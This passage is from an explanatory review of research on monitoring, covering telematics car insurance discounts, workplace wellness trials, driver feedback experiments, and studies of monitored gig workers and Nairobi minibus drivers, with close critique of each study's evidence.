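Other simplifications make monitoring look better than it was. Between 5% and 20% of customers left the insurer after each half-year, and a driver who leaves loses the discount. If 20% left each time, the expected total after three half-years would be just under $93 instead of $117. The $632 is also for the whole policy, while Jin and Vasserman's model deals only with liability cover, which pays for harm to other people and cost $380 on average. If the discounts applied only to liability cover, the average driver would need four half-years to pass $93.

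The $93 is an estimate that depends on the model. Jin and Vasserman could make it because the insurer changed the sign-up discount over time and did not offer monitoring in every state or for every car, so they could see how take-up varied with the terms. As a check, they used the model to predict choices in one state after its rules on minimum cover had changed, a period they had left out of the estimation. The model predicted that 17.9% of eligible customers would choose monitoring, and 17.6% did, which is a good sign that it captures take-up.

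### Who else gains, and what sharing the data would do

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme produced a net gain of $13.30 per driver per year, averaged across the whole market, including the large majority of drivers who were never monitored. Consumers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while rivals lost $6.20 because some of their safer customers left. Most of the net gain came from safer driving, without which it would have been $4.80.

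The insurer's gain depended on knowing something that its rivals did not. Suppose a driver appears to cost $1,000 a year to insure, but monitoring shows that the true cost is $700. Rivals still quote $1,000, so the insurer can offer $900, which saves the driver $100 and leaves the insurer $200. It uses such profits to pay for sign-up discounts and for the monitoring, which costs about $35 per driver.

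Jin and Vasserman then modelled a rule that would force the insurer to share its monitoring data with rivals. In the example, a rival could now offer the driver $750, so the insurer would have to match that offer and keep only $50. The insurer would then have less reason to pay people to sign up, and fewer would. Rivals would benefit from data they had not paid to collect.

| | Actual practice | Most profitable prices, data kept private | Data shared with rivals |
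|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Sign-up discount | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Effect of the score on renewal prices (actual practice = 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Insurer's profit per driver per year | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Consumers' gain over actual practice | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

Jin and Vasserman conclude that forced sharing would reduce monitoring and leave consumers worse off. That is true if the alternative is the middle column, in which the insurer sets its most profitable prices, but the insurer was not doing so. Compared with what it actually did, forced sharing would slightly increase monitoring, from 3.0% to 3.4% of the market, and consumers would gain $2.20 each. The case against sharing therefore depends on the insurer being willing and able to offer the 22.1% sign-up discount.

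In the scenario shown in the middle column, drivers who join would get a much larger discount at the start, but a good score would earn them about a fifth less at renewal than it did in practice. The total gain from the programme would still rise from about $13 to about $21 per driver, according to the NBER summary.

The model makes strong assumptions about sharing: that rivals can use the data as well as the insurer can, that no rival runs its own programme, and that drivers dislike monitoring no more when several companies can see the results than when only one can. If wider sharing put people off, take-up would fall further than the model predicts. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise modelled on patents, in which an insurer would keep the data to itself for a short time and then have to share it.

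### When the privacy terms change

Drivers respond to what an insurer does with their data. *Privacy Concerns, Economic Benefits, and Consumer Decisions* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2021) is a follow-up that uses records from the same source as their earlier work. Partway through the period studied, the insurer promised to limit how it used and kept drivers' location data. Soleymanian and colleagues estimate that about 10% more people joined than would have without the promise. With take-up of around 30%, that is roughly three extra people in every hundred customers.

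The promise made no significant difference to people already in the programme. They had agreed to the old terms, so they may have been the customers least worried about location data.

News of a data breach at another company had the opposite pattern. In December 2013, the department store chain Target announced a large breach unrelated to the insurer, and drivers who were being monitored at the time became more likely to drop out. Evidently, people who had already accepted monitoring could still change their minds about the risk.

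Both findings rest on comparing behaviour before and after an event, and other things changed over the same months. Many rival insurers also tightened their location policies, so drivers may have been responding to a general change in the industry. Soleymanian and colleagues could also estimate only how much joining put drivers off overall, including the bother of the device, and not how much of that was due to privacy. But the device was just as much bother after the promise as before it, so the extra sign-ups suggest that part of what looks like a fixed dislike of monitoring is concern about secondary use.

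### Maryland: most of one state's market

Records from single insurers are detailed but old, and the two insurers may not have been typical. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) covers a wider market and later years. The state regulator surveyed 18 insurers that together held 81% of Maryland's car insurance market. Sixteen had a telematics programme that priced policies on driving behaviour. The survey excluded programmes that charge only by the mile.

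| End of year | Policies enrolled | Share of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 208,833 | 9.5% |
| 2022 | 279,984 | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 303,845 | 13.2% |

Enrolment rose by 45% in two years, growing by 34% in 2022 and by less than 9% in 2023. The number of companies that reported using telematics in a separate annual return barely changed, from 53 in 2021 to 54 in 2023 with a dip in between, although the Maryland Insurance Administration concludes that more and more insurers are adopting it. The growth in enrolment seems to have come mainly from existing programmes signing up more people.

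Growth has also been slower than the industry once expected. Soleymanian and colleagues cite a 2014 forecast by the software company SAS that telematics programmes would bring in more than a quarter of insurers' premium revenue by 2020. In Maryland, enrolment was still about half that level in 2023, although this is only one state and its figures count policies instead of revenue.

Maryland is a useful place to measure voluntary take-up because, with a few exceptions, its law stops insurers from making telematics a condition of cover. Almost all the insurers said their programmes were completely voluntary. However, the person being monitored is not always the one who agreed to it, because some insurers let the policyholder decide for everyone who drives a car with a device in it, and an adult can consent for a teenager on the policy.

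According to the survey's most widely quoted figures, telematics lowered the renewal premium for 31% of enrolled policies in 2023, raised it for 24% and made no difference for the other 45%.

Consumer advocates took this as proof that insurers oversell the savings. In *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, DeLong (2025) argued that most drivers did not save money by enrolling. DeLong pointed out that the advertised discounts of 30% or 40% are maximums, which only near-perfect drivers can reach. Some insurers, including Allstate, GEICO and Progressive, also raise prices for bad scores, while others, such as State Farm and USAA, say they do not.

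Insurers present their programmes as a way for careful drivers to pay less. Progressive tells customers that most people get a discount, and Soleymanian and colleagues found that more than 99% of monitored drivers earned one at the insurer they studied.

Both claims can be true because they compare different prices. The Maryland figures show whether telematics changed the premium at one renewal, not whether a driver pays less than they would without the programme. Suppose a driver joined in 2021, cut a $1,000 premium to $880 and still had the same discount in 2023. That driver saves $120 a year but is counted in the 45% with no change. Such cases are probably common, since many of the insurers said a driver's score stays the same until the driver asks to be monitored again.

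Timing also inflates the "no change" group, because some people who joined in 2023 did not reach a renewal until 2024, and their premiums could not have changed before then. An increase may mean only that a driver's discount shrank, and that driver could still be paying less than an unmonitored one. The survey therefore does not establish DeLong's claim that most drivers did not save, or the regulator's own statement that enrolling gave drivers only about a 31% chance of a lower premium.

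The survey could also make the programmes look better than they are. It leaves out anyone who cancelled their policy or left the programme during the year, and drivers with bad scores had the most reason to leave. It would also record "no change" for a driver who was already paying a surcharge and went on paying it. To settle the question, insurers would have to report what each monitored customer would have paid without monitoring, which the regulator did not ask them to do.

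DeLong also read the low enrolment as a sign that most people are wary of letting an insurer "ride shotgun in their car". A take-up figure such as this 13% cannot establish that by itself. DeLong adds that some insurers preselect telematics in online quotes, so some enrollees may not have thought much about it.

The insurers' answers give wary drivers some grounds for concern. Eleven of the 16 use an outside company to collect the data. Many insurers keep it for 5 to 25 years, and a few keep it indefinitely, partly to help design future products and prices. All 16 said they explain their privacy terms and get the policyholder's consent before enrolment, but Maryland sets no standard for how clearly they must explain the terms.

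## Randomised trials with volunteer drivers and employees

Jin and Vasserman had to separate the effect of monitoring from differences in who joined. Randomised trials avoid this difficulty because researchers choose at random who gets a tracker, a reward or weekly feedback, so large groups start out similar.

Most trials provide better evidence about whether monitoring changed people's behaviour than about how many of those invited joined, because they begin with volunteers. The Illinois Workplace Wellness Study is unusual because it also randomly assigned the size of the reward for joining.

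### Paying people different amounts to join

For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019), Jones, Molitor and Reif invited 12,459 University of Illinois employees in July 2016 to fill in a 15-minute health survey for a $30 gift card, and 4,834 (39%) did so. The researchers then offered 3,300 of these volunteers, picked at random, a two-year wellness programme called iThrive. The other 1,534 formed a control group that could not join.

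iThrive began with a 20-minute health screening, at which a clinician measured weight and blood pressure and tested a drop of blood for cholesterol and glucose. An online questionnaire about habits followed. Workers who completed both could then take classes in subjects such as weight management or tai chi, and the university gave them paid time off to take part. Like most of the wellness market, this is fairly mild monitoring.

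A random draw set each worker's payment for completing the screening and questionnaire at $0, $100 or $200, and workers learned only their own amount. NBER's *Assessing an Illinois Workplace Wellness Program* (2018) reports how the payment affected whether workers joined.

| Reward for screening and questionnaire | Share who completed both | Extra reward money per extra person |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 47% | – |
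| $100 | 59% | About $500 |
| $200 | 63% | About $1,700 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If the university offers 100 workers $100 each, it pays 59 of them, or $5,900. If it offers $200, it pays 63, or $12,600. The extra $6,700 brings in only four more people, because most of it goes to the 59 who would have come for $100. US law limits the size of wellness rewards, but on these figures an employer would start wasting money long before it reached $1,000.

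Because only the sign-up reward S varied, the draw also gives a rough picture of how much people minded. About 47% of these workers were willing to do the screening without being paid for it, although some may have wanted the rewards for the classes that followed. Another 12% needed up to $100, and 4% needed between $100 and $200. The remaining 37% turned down $200 for a short screening and a questionnaire.

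Jin and Vasserman estimated a much narrower spread for drivers, about half of whom had a monitoring disutility between $80 and $105. Some of the 37% probably disliked the idea of a health check at work. Others may never have opened the email, in which case a bigger reward would not have changed their response.

Rewards for the classes had a larger effect. Workers offered $75 per class were 12 percentage points more likely to finish one than workers offered $25. They were also about five points more likely to complete the screening, which was required to enrol in a class.

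Rewards for screening and rewards for classes attracted different people. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health* (2019), a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that larger screening rewards made participation more even across different types of employee. Larger class rewards widened the gap in participation between workers with healthy habits and the rest. A payment can persuade someone who dislikes exercise to attend one short appointment, but a payment for attending a fitness class for weeks is worth most to someone who would enjoy it anyway.

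### Healthier people joined, but the programme changed little

Across all reward levels, 56% of the workers offered iThrive completed the screening and questionnaire in the first year. Only 27% finished an autumn class, and 22% finished a spring class.

In the year before the programme, employees who went on to complete the screening and questionnaire had cost the health plan $1,384 less, on average, than those who did not. They had also visited the campus gym more often, were much more likely to have run in a local race, and were less likely to be among the lowest-paid quarter of staff. This is advantageous selection, as in car insurance. But the volunteers were not simply the healthiest workers, since people with no medical spending were less likely to join, and those who finished a class had taken more sick leave beforehand than those who did not.

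An employer that compared participants with non-participants would therefore have concluded that iThrive was a success. Jones and colleagues deliberately made that comparison and compared its result with that of the random draw.

| First-year outcome | Participants compared with non-participants | Effect of taking part, estimated from the random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $137 lower | $18 higher |
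| Days at the campus gym per year | 3.5 more | 0.1 fewer |
| Share who ran in the local race | 5.9 points higher | 0.3 points higher |
| Share who left the university | 8.0 points lower | 2.2 points lower |

None of the effects in the right-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Jones and colleagues compared everyone who was offered the programme, including those who ignored the offer, with everyone who was not. They then scaled up the difference because only some of those offered the programme took part.

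Comparing participants' spending with non-participants' gives a misleading estimate of the programme's effect. Participants spent $137 a month less during the programme, but they had already been spending $115 a month less before it began. Adjusting for many known differences, including past spending, health and pay, reduced the $137 gap only to $104. The two groups evidently also differed in ways the researchers had not measured, such as how much people cared about their health.

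The programme changed two of the 42 outcomes that Jones and colleagues examined after a year. Workers offered the programme were about four percentage points more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and about six points more likely to say that management prioritised health and safety. The second effect faded in the following year. After 30 months, the programme still had no detectable effect on medical spending, sick leave, promotion or gym visits.

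The study's null results on medical spending and absence were precise enough to rule out 84% of 112 earlier estimates of wellness programmes' effects on these outcomes. A widely cited 2010 review by Baicker, Cutler and Song had put the saving in medical costs at $3.27 for every dollar spent. Many of the earlier studies compared volunteers with people who had declined. Jones and colleagues also found signs that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published.

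Reif, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health*, followed the same workers' health for two years. They found no significant change in weight, blood pressure, cholesterol, diagnoses or visits to the doctor. The workers offered iThrive did come to believe they were less likely to have high cholesterol, high blood pressure and similar problems. At two years, the physical measurements cover only the 1,761 of the original 4,834 workers who returned for testing, though those who returned from each group had been similar at the start.

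A non-randomised comparison can be more reliable if it follows changes over time. Yu, Abraham and colleagues, in *Impact of a workplace physical activity tracking program on biometric health outcomes* (2017), studied a large US food manufacturer whose staff could log exercise through a website, a phone or a wearable. Users were healthier than non-users from the start, so Yu and colleagues compared how much each group changed. Body mass index fell by about 1% among users relative to non-users, and cholesterol and blood pressure did not change detectably. The 1% figure may overstate the tracker's effect, because people often start tracking their exercise when they have already decided to lose weight.

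An employer might still profit from a programme that does not improve health if it attracts healthy workers, much as Jin and Vasserman's insurer profited from attracting careful drivers. Jones and colleagues calculated that iThrive would have paid for itself if it had raised the share of staff who resembled its participants by 4.3 percentage points. But iThrive had no detectable effect on who stayed at the university, so any such gain would have to come through recruitment, which the study could not measure.

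### Warehouse workers and step counters

University employees are not typical workers, so a second trial in a very different workplace is useful. In *Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019), Song and Baicker, who had both worked on the optimistic 2010 review, tested a programme at BJ's Wholesale Club, a chain of warehouse stores in the eastern United States. Most staff were paid hourly, and full-time workers made about $25,000 a year, according to J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*.

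Song and Baicker randomly assigned worksites, instead of individuals, in a trial covering 32,974 employees. At 20 sites, dietitians ran eight courses on nutrition, exercise and stress, and workers typically got a $25 gift card for each one they completed. The other 140 sites got no programme. About 35% of workers at the 20 sites took part in some of the programme, and participants were more likely than non-participants to be women, non-white or full-time salaried staff.

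After 18 months, 70% of workers surveyed at the programme sites said they exercised regularly, compared with 62% at similar sites without the programme, and 69% said they were actively managing their weight, compared with 55%. But the two groups did not differ significantly in any of ten clinical measures, including weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, or in medical spending, absence or job performance.

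Workers may have exercised more, but not enough to affect their health. They may also have given the answers they had learned were right during months of sessions with a dietitian. In the Illinois study, the university's gyms recorded every visit by swipe card, which provided a check on one habit, and those records showed no increase.

The BJ's programme later grew to 25 sites and twelve courses. *The Impact of Workplace Wellness on Health Care Spending* (Song and Baicker, 2020), the analysis plan for the longer trial, lists a team step challenge with a fitness device as one of the courses. It also notes that workers could log steps from a wearable for about half of 2017. MedCity News reported that after three years there was still no significant difference in health, medical spending or staff retention. Because tracking was a small part of the programme, this result provides little evidence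 about wearables in particular.

A trial in Singapore, reported in *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (2016), tested trackers more directly. Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues divided 800 full-time workers from 13 organisations into four groups. One group got neither a tracker nor a reward. The other three got a Fitbit Zip, a small clip-on step counter. One of these groups had no reward, another could earn cash for being active, and the third could earn money for charity.

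Finkelstein said in a press release quoted in Healio's *Activity trackers fail to improve health outcomes, with or without incentives* (2016) that people with trackers recorded no change in their step count over the year but did about 16 more minutes of aerobic activity a week. They did not lose weight, and their blood pressure and fitness did not improve, with or without the rewards. All 800 participants had agreed in advance to accept whichever group they were assigned, so the trial tested how trackers affect people who are willing to use them but did not measure how many people are willing.

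### Drivers, phones and weekly feedback

Monitoring has changed driving more clearly than it has changed health. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran two trials to reduce phone use while driving among customers of Progressive's Snapshot. Participants in the first trial (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024, *Feedback and financial incentives for reducing cell phone use while driving*) had been using the Snapshot app for one to two months. The typical participant held a phone for 216 seconds per hour of driving.

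Progressive emailed invitations to 17,663 customers who had already accepted its monitoring, and 2,109 of them (12%) agreed to take part. The trial offered most participants a chance of extra money. A few of the 88% who did not respond may have objected to researchers seeing their data, but most are very unlikely to have been objecting to monitoring itself.

The trial lasted seven weeks in early summer 2019. Drivers received weekly feedback comparing their phone use with that of similar people, and the rewards also depended on that comparison.

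| Weekly feedback | Reward | Phone use compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| No | None (control group) | – |
| Yes | None | No significant change |
| No | Up to $50 at the end | No significant change |
| Yes | Up to $50 at the end | 38 seconds per hour less |
| Yes | Up to $7.15 a week, presented as the driver's to lose | 56 seconds per hour less |
| Yes | Up to $14.29 a week, presented as the driver's to lose | 42 seconds per hour less |

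Paying $7.15 a week for seven weeks reduced phone use by 21%, compared with 15% for a single payment at the end with feedback, according to Penn Medicine. Both schemes cost $50. Doubling the weekly amount brought no further improvement. But the five groups that got feedback, money or both did not differ significantly from one another, so the trial is weak evidence for ranking them. It supports the narrower conclusion that feedback and money together reduced phone use.

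The second Snapshot trial, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, involved 1,653 customers who often held their phones while driving. Over ten weeks, all of them received information about the danger. Adding a phone mount and tips made little difference. Drivers who also had weekly goals and a competition with other drivers cut their phone use by about a fifth compared with the control group, and those who could win money as well cut it by more than a quarter.

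Progressive had an interest in good results. It recruited the drivers and helped pay for the first trial, and some of the co-authors worked for Progressive or had worked for Cambridge Mobile Telematics, one of its contractors. Random assignment limits how much that interest could distort the comparison between groups, but it did not affect which interventions the researchers chose to test.

A third trial was closer to the ordinary insurance product. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues ran it for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US road safety charity funded partly by insurers affiliated with the AAA motoring clubs, and reported it in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025). They recruited drivers through social media advertisements. An app recorded everyone's driving for six weeks, and the 1,449 drivers in the main part of the trial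 then spent twelve weeks in one of four groups.

The control group got no feedback and no reward. A second group got weekly text messages about speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and phone use, similar to those an insurer would send. Drivers in the third group focused each week on one habit that the researchers chose, and drivers in the fourth group chose their own. Everyone outside the control group could earn up to $100 for driving safely overall.

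All three of these groups drove more safely than the control group, speeding 11% to 13% less, braking hard 16% to 21% less and accelerating rapidly 16% to 25% less. Focusing on one habit did not help significantly more than the standard messages, whoever picked the habit. Drivers who opened more of their weekly reports improved more, but this is again the naive comparison, because keen drivers are more likely both to read the reports and to improve.

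Phone use did not fall in any group. One likely reason is that the $100 depended on driving as a whole, so a driver could earn more by braking gently while still reading messages. The Snapshot trials based payment on phone use alone. Ignoring a phone may also be harder than braking earlier, which would fit Soleymanian and colleagues' finding that monitored drivers braked more gently but drove just as far.

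In all three trials the app also recorded the control group, so the results measure what feedback and rewards add once a person is already monitored. If people drive better because an app is recording them, the control groups improved too, and the comparison excludes that effect. This makes the trials hard to compare with the 30% fall in claims that Jin and Vasserman reported, which combined the effects of the device, its feedback and the discount.

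### When the rewards stop

The Singapore rewards ended after six months, and participants could then choose whether to keep wearing the tracker. Fortune (2016) reported that about 40% had stopped wearing it by then. Cash raised activity the most while it was paid, but the gain had disappeared six months after the payments ended. Finkelstein and colleagues concluded that rewards would probably have to continue long term, because removing them might itself reduce activity.

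Drivers kept their gains better. In the AAA trial, drivers who had received feedback and rewards generally kept driving more safely than the control group for the six weeks after the feedback and rewards stopped, although some differences in individual habits were no longer significant. In the second Snapshot trial, the groups that had cut their phone use kept it down for the remaining weeks of their insurance monitoring period.

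Ebert and colleagues think the AAA drivers had formed habits, and argue that this eases the worry that insurance discounts reward risky people who drive safely only while monitored. However, the trial did not test how people drive when unmonitored. The drivers lost their feedback and their chance of a reward, but the app kept recording throughout the six weeks, and they knew it. The Snapshot drivers also still had a discount at stake.

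Jin and Vasserman's insurer did remove the device, and claims then rose. Both findings could be right if people stay careful without payment while they are still being recorded. A six-week follow-up is also short compared with the six months in Singapore, and gentle braking takes less effort to keep up than exercise.

### The people outside the trials

The AAA and Snapshot results come from people who agreed both to monitoring and to research. They establish what feedback and money did for those people but not what the same programme would do for everyone else. If s is the share of people who volunteer, b the effect on them and r the effect on those who refuse, the average effect of giving the programme to everyone is

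s × b + (1 – s) × r

A trial among volunteers can measure their response, b, but not the response of people who refused to join, r. In the first Snapshot trial, the share who volunteered, s, was 12%, and the best version of the programme cut their phone use by 21%. Suppose Progressive had imposed that version on all 17,663 customers it invited, and that they all initially used their phones equally. If the refusers had responded as the volunteers did, overall phone use would have fallen by 21%. If they had ignored the programme, it would have fallen by only 0.12 × 21%, or 2.5%. If they had resented it and used their phones 5% more, overall use would have risen by about 2%.

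There are reasons to expect r to be either higher or lower than b. People who volunteer for a safe-driving study may already want to improve, which would make refusers harder to influence. But refusers may also have worse habits and so more room to improve, as J-PAL suggests of the workers who stayed out of the wellness programmes. Some refusers object strongly enough to fight a programme, as employee revolts have shown, and an average for volunteers does not reflect their resistance.

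The workplace trials provide slightly broader evidence. At BJ's, company records covered everyone at the chosen sites, including workers who ignored the programme, so Song and Baicker could measure the effect of offering it to a whole workforce. That is the right figure for an employer deciding whether to offer a voluntary programme, but it doesn't show what would happen if the employer made participation compulsory.

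The University of Illinois had records on the 7,625 employees who never enrolled in the study. They had higher medical spending and used the gym less than those who enrolled, so employees were already self-selecting when they joined the study, before they had heard of iThrive. Multiplying the 39% who enrolled by the 56% who then completed the screening gives about 22%, a better estimate than 56% of the take-up an ordinary employer might see.

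The randomly assigned rewards also brought in some reluctant people. Workers who completed the screening after being offered $100 or $200 had previously spent about $79 a month more on medical care than those who completed it without a reward, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The people persuaded by money were therefore probably less healthy than those who would have taken part anyway. The pattern could differ among those who turned down $200, and testing this with a larger reward would be expensive.

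## Experiments on monitored workers

Employees at BJ's and the University of Illinois could ignore the wellness programmes without losing much. Ordinary workplace monitoring is harder to refuse, because the company that monitors workers also pays their wages. Workers who hate it can quit, but many stay and may show their objection by putting in less effort, breaking rules or demanding higher pay.

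Workers who can formally decline monitoring may still have little real choice. On the freelance platform Upwork, workers can decline software that saves screenshots, measures their clicks and keystrokes and sometimes photographs them through a webcam. But those who decline give up Upwork's guarantee of payment when a client refuses to pay, according to BuzzFeed News' *Upwork Freelancers Who Want Guaranteed Pay Have To Opt In*. A freelancer with savings and regular clients can do without the guarantee, but one who needs this week's money probably can't.

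### The hidden costs of control

Employers usually monitor people to stop them slacking, but a worker who would have worked hard anyway may take it as an insult. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a laboratory game for two players. The worker started with 120 points and the boss with none. The worker then chose a number of points, x, to give up, and the boss received twice that number, so they ended with

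worker: 120 – x
boss: 2x

A worker who gave up 30 of their 120 points kept 90, and the boss got 60. Before the worker chose how much to give, the boss could set a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group, or leave the choice free. A purely selfish worker would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a boss who expects selfishness should always set one.

| Minimum the boss could impose | Average x when left free | Average x when controlled | Boss's average loss from controlling |
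|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 2.6 |

The last column is twice the difference between the two before it. Control forced selfish workers to give a little more, but many of the generous ones cut back. With a low minimum, the boss lost far more from these cuts than the selfish workers' extra points added. At a minimum of 20, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Most of the workers who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk they saw the control as a sign of distrust.

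The result became well known, but later findings have been weaker. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010), a paper in the Jena Economic Research series, reports three repetitions of the game with 364 students, using the low and medium minimums. The results largely conflicted with the original. Workers reacted to control, but the cost to the boss was mostly small. In another version of the game, the cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players, which fits the idea that people resent being singled out for distrust more than they resent a rule.

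The game also differs from monitoring. The boss limits what the worker can do but learns nothing new by doing so, and the players are strangers with no job to lose. In *Adverse effects of control*, Herz and Zihlmann (2025) studied the question on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, where the workers did not know they were in an experiment.

The workers got $1 for extracting information from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches. They could skip a picture by declaring it unreadable, although only two of the 20 were. At first nobody checked their answers, and everyone was paid regardless. For a second set of 20, half the workers carried on as before. The other half were told that a computer would count their "unreadable" answers and that they would lose the dollar if they gave more than eight.

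Herz and Zihlmann made this control easy to evade so that any change in performance would come mostly from how workers felt about being controlled. A lazy worker could declare a picture readable and type in nonsense. Correct answers fell by 5.5%. They fell by 8.7% among the half of workers who had spent the most time on the first set, while the other half did no worse than before. The fall was 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures, with no significant change on the easiest third.

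The average can therefore understate the damage. If an employer mainly needs people for the difficult cases, a 20.5% fall there matters more than steady work on easy ones. But the experiment does not show that useful monitoring would backfire, because Herz and Zihlmann deliberately removed nearly all of its benefit. They also combined the check with a threat to withhold pay, and some workers may have resented the threat more than the check.

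### What gig workers want in return

Hidden drawbacks of monitoring include reduced effort and the extra pay that workers demand to take a monitored job. *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* reports experiments on this extra pay with workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a similar marketplace. The experiments varied how much information the employer would collect, whether it disclosed its monitoring policy, and whether workers could remove sensitive information.

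On average, workers needed an extra $1.80 an hour on Mechanical Turk and $1.60 on Prolific to accept monitoring, or about 37.5% and 28.6% of their average hourly pay. Average pay on Mechanical Turk was therefore about $4.80 an hour, so ten hours of work would cost an employer $48 without monitoring and $66 with it. The employer would lose money on monitoring unless it improved the work by more than a third or the employer recruited only the workers who minded it least.

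Jin and Vasserman's $93 for half a year of monitored driving comes to about 50 cents an hour for someone who drives an hour a day, less than a third of what the gig workers wanted. The ratio is rough because the methods differ, but there are reasons to expect a gap. A driving score covers one activity, while screenshots can capture a private message or a bank balance. A bad report can also cost a worker the whole payment.

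Some workers can benefit from being monitored. In February 2014, the platform Freelancer introduced a monitoring system for hourly projects but not for fixed-price ones. The system let employers check workers' effort through records such as screenshots. Liang (2019), in *IT-enabled Monitoring in the Gig Economy*, compared 3,099 hourly projects with 5,383 similar fixed-price ones and found that monitoring raised the number of bids on hourly projects by 24.7%. Most of the extra bids came from people with no experience on the platform.

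The reason is that newcomers have no ratings. Before the change, an employer who worried about paying for idle hours would choose someone whose past clients vouched for their effort. Once employers could partly check effort through screenshots, they cared less about a reputation for effort but just as much about a reputation for skill. Liang, Hong and Gu (2025), in *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms*, describe the newcomer's difficulty as a "cold start", in which workers without a record struggle to get the work they need to build one.

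The newcomers resemble young drivers, who also had little track record and were more likely than older drivers to join the insurance programme that Soleymanian and colleagues studied. Established freelancers lost some of their advantage and faced more competition. The 24.7% figure could be too high if some bidders moved from fixed-price to hourly projects, because each move would raise the hourly total and lower the fixed-price total, exaggerating the gap between them.

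Gender is a poor guide to who will accept monitoring, since studies have found opposite results. In the Mechanical Turk and Prolific experiments, women were more willing than men to accept it, because they worried less about privacy and expected monitoring to protect their pay. Liang had found that women avoided monitored jobs more than men did, and concluded that this widened the gender pay gap on the platform.

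### Minibus drivers in Nairobi

Most workers in one Kenyan experiment said they liked being monitored. For *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) put tracking devices in 255 of Nairobi's privately owned minibuses, called matatus, to record location, hours, distance and safety violations such as speeding. All the drivers knew about the devices, but for six months only about half of the owners, chosen at random, could see the data on a phone app.

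A matatu owner hires a driver by the day and sets a target, the sum in fares the driver must hand over by evening. The driver keeps the rest, and the owner pays for repairs. The owner cannot see how many passengers got on or how the driver treated the vehicle.

This arrangement encourages drivers to damage the bus. In an invented example, a shortcut along a rough, unlicensed road brings in $3 more in fares but does $5 of damage. The driver takes it, because the owner bears the damage. Both would be better off if the driver kept to the proper route and the owner lowered the target by $4, since the driver would gain $4 instead of $3 and the owner would lose $4 instead of $5. But the owner can't check which route the driver takes, so they never make this bargain. A tracker lets the owner check, which makes the driver's promise to keep to the proper route believable.

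Owners who could see the monitoring data cut their drivers' daily target by about 5%, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). The drivers kept closer to the licensed routes, repair costs fell by roughly 45%, and profits were up by almost 14% by the fourth month.

The drivers did less well. They earned about as much as other drivers but worked about 10% longer, in a job where 14-hour days were already common. They were also less able to understate their takings. *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth*, a World Bank blog post by Kelley, reports that unreported fares fell by about $1 a day, or 16%.

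In *Monitoring in Target Contracts*, an earlier version of the study, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2021) estimated that before monitoring, the arrangement was worth $442 to the driver over its expected life, above what the driver could earn elsewhere. Monitoring cut that by $31 and raised the owner's share by $41. In another version of the calculation, drivers gained too, but only if the new routine was less unpleasant than the old one despite the longer hours, which Kelley and colleagues thought unlikely.

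Yet 98% of drivers told researchers they preferred driving with the device. UC Santa Cruz attributes this to greater trust between drivers and owners. Careful drivers had often struggled to convince suspicious owners that they drove carefully, and now had a record to show them. According to Kelley, 65% of drivers said the device made their job easier, and many cited the owner's trust as the reason.

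These answers need some caution. In the 2021 version, which put the preference at 96%, only 60% of drivers replied to the survey, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Only a quarter said that their relationship with the owner had improved, while nearly three quarters reported no change. If most drivers noticed no improvement, greater trust cannot explain why almost all of them preferred the device. Some may have liked it for other reasons, such as recovering a stolen vehicle, a common use of trackers in Kenya. The drivers also had no option to remove the device, so the experiment did not measure take-up.

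Passengers gained little from the app. It showed owners every recorded instance of speeding and sharp braking, but Kelley reports that neither became less frequent. Drivers did cut back on the off-route driving that damaged the owners' vehicles. When the researchers paid some drivers up to $6 a day for driving safely, speeding alerts fell by 33% and sharp braking by 17%. As in the American trials with volunteer drivers, people changed the behaviour that somebody rewarded. Owners had little reason to reward safe driving when their repair bills didn't depend on it.

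### Performance, stress and rule-breaking

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines results from 70 samples of workers. It reports correlations, which range from –1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | –0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
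| Performance | –0.01 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful behaviour | 0.09 |

These correlations are all small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between workers. Employers normally justify monitoring by its effect on performance, but that effect is almost exactly zero on average.

A second review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* by Ravid, White and colleagues, similarly found no gain in performance from monitoring that lacked an explicit purpose. The final version, published in 2022, covered 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance at all, and found that monitoring raises stress regardless of its form.

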